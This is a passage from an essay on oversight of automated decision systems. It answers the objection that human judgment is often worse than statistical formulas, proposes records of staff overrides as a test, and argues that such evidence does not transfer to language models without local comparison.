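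A stronger objection is that people often judge worse than automated systems do. Formulas have usually matched or beaten experts at prediction, credit managers refused people on hunches, and Illinois officials sold parole. An oversight scheme that sent every decision back to unaided staff could easily do more harm than the system it replaced. None of the tests requires such a scheme. An organisation can let software decide and still accept the burden of proof, and a record of overrides would show whether staff were improving the software's decisions. If staff were making them worse, the organisation could reasonably restrict overrides and keep a separate route of appeal. Where people make the decisions, they should have to keep similar records, because otherwise nobody can tell which method is better.

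The evidence for formulas is also narrower than the objection suggests. As Recht argues, comparing predictions settles little when people disagree about the goal. The studies also concern formulas fitted to a particular task, so their results don't show how well a language model would judge a veterans' contract. An agency that wants to rely on such a model would have to repeat the comparison with its own cases and the staff who now decide them.
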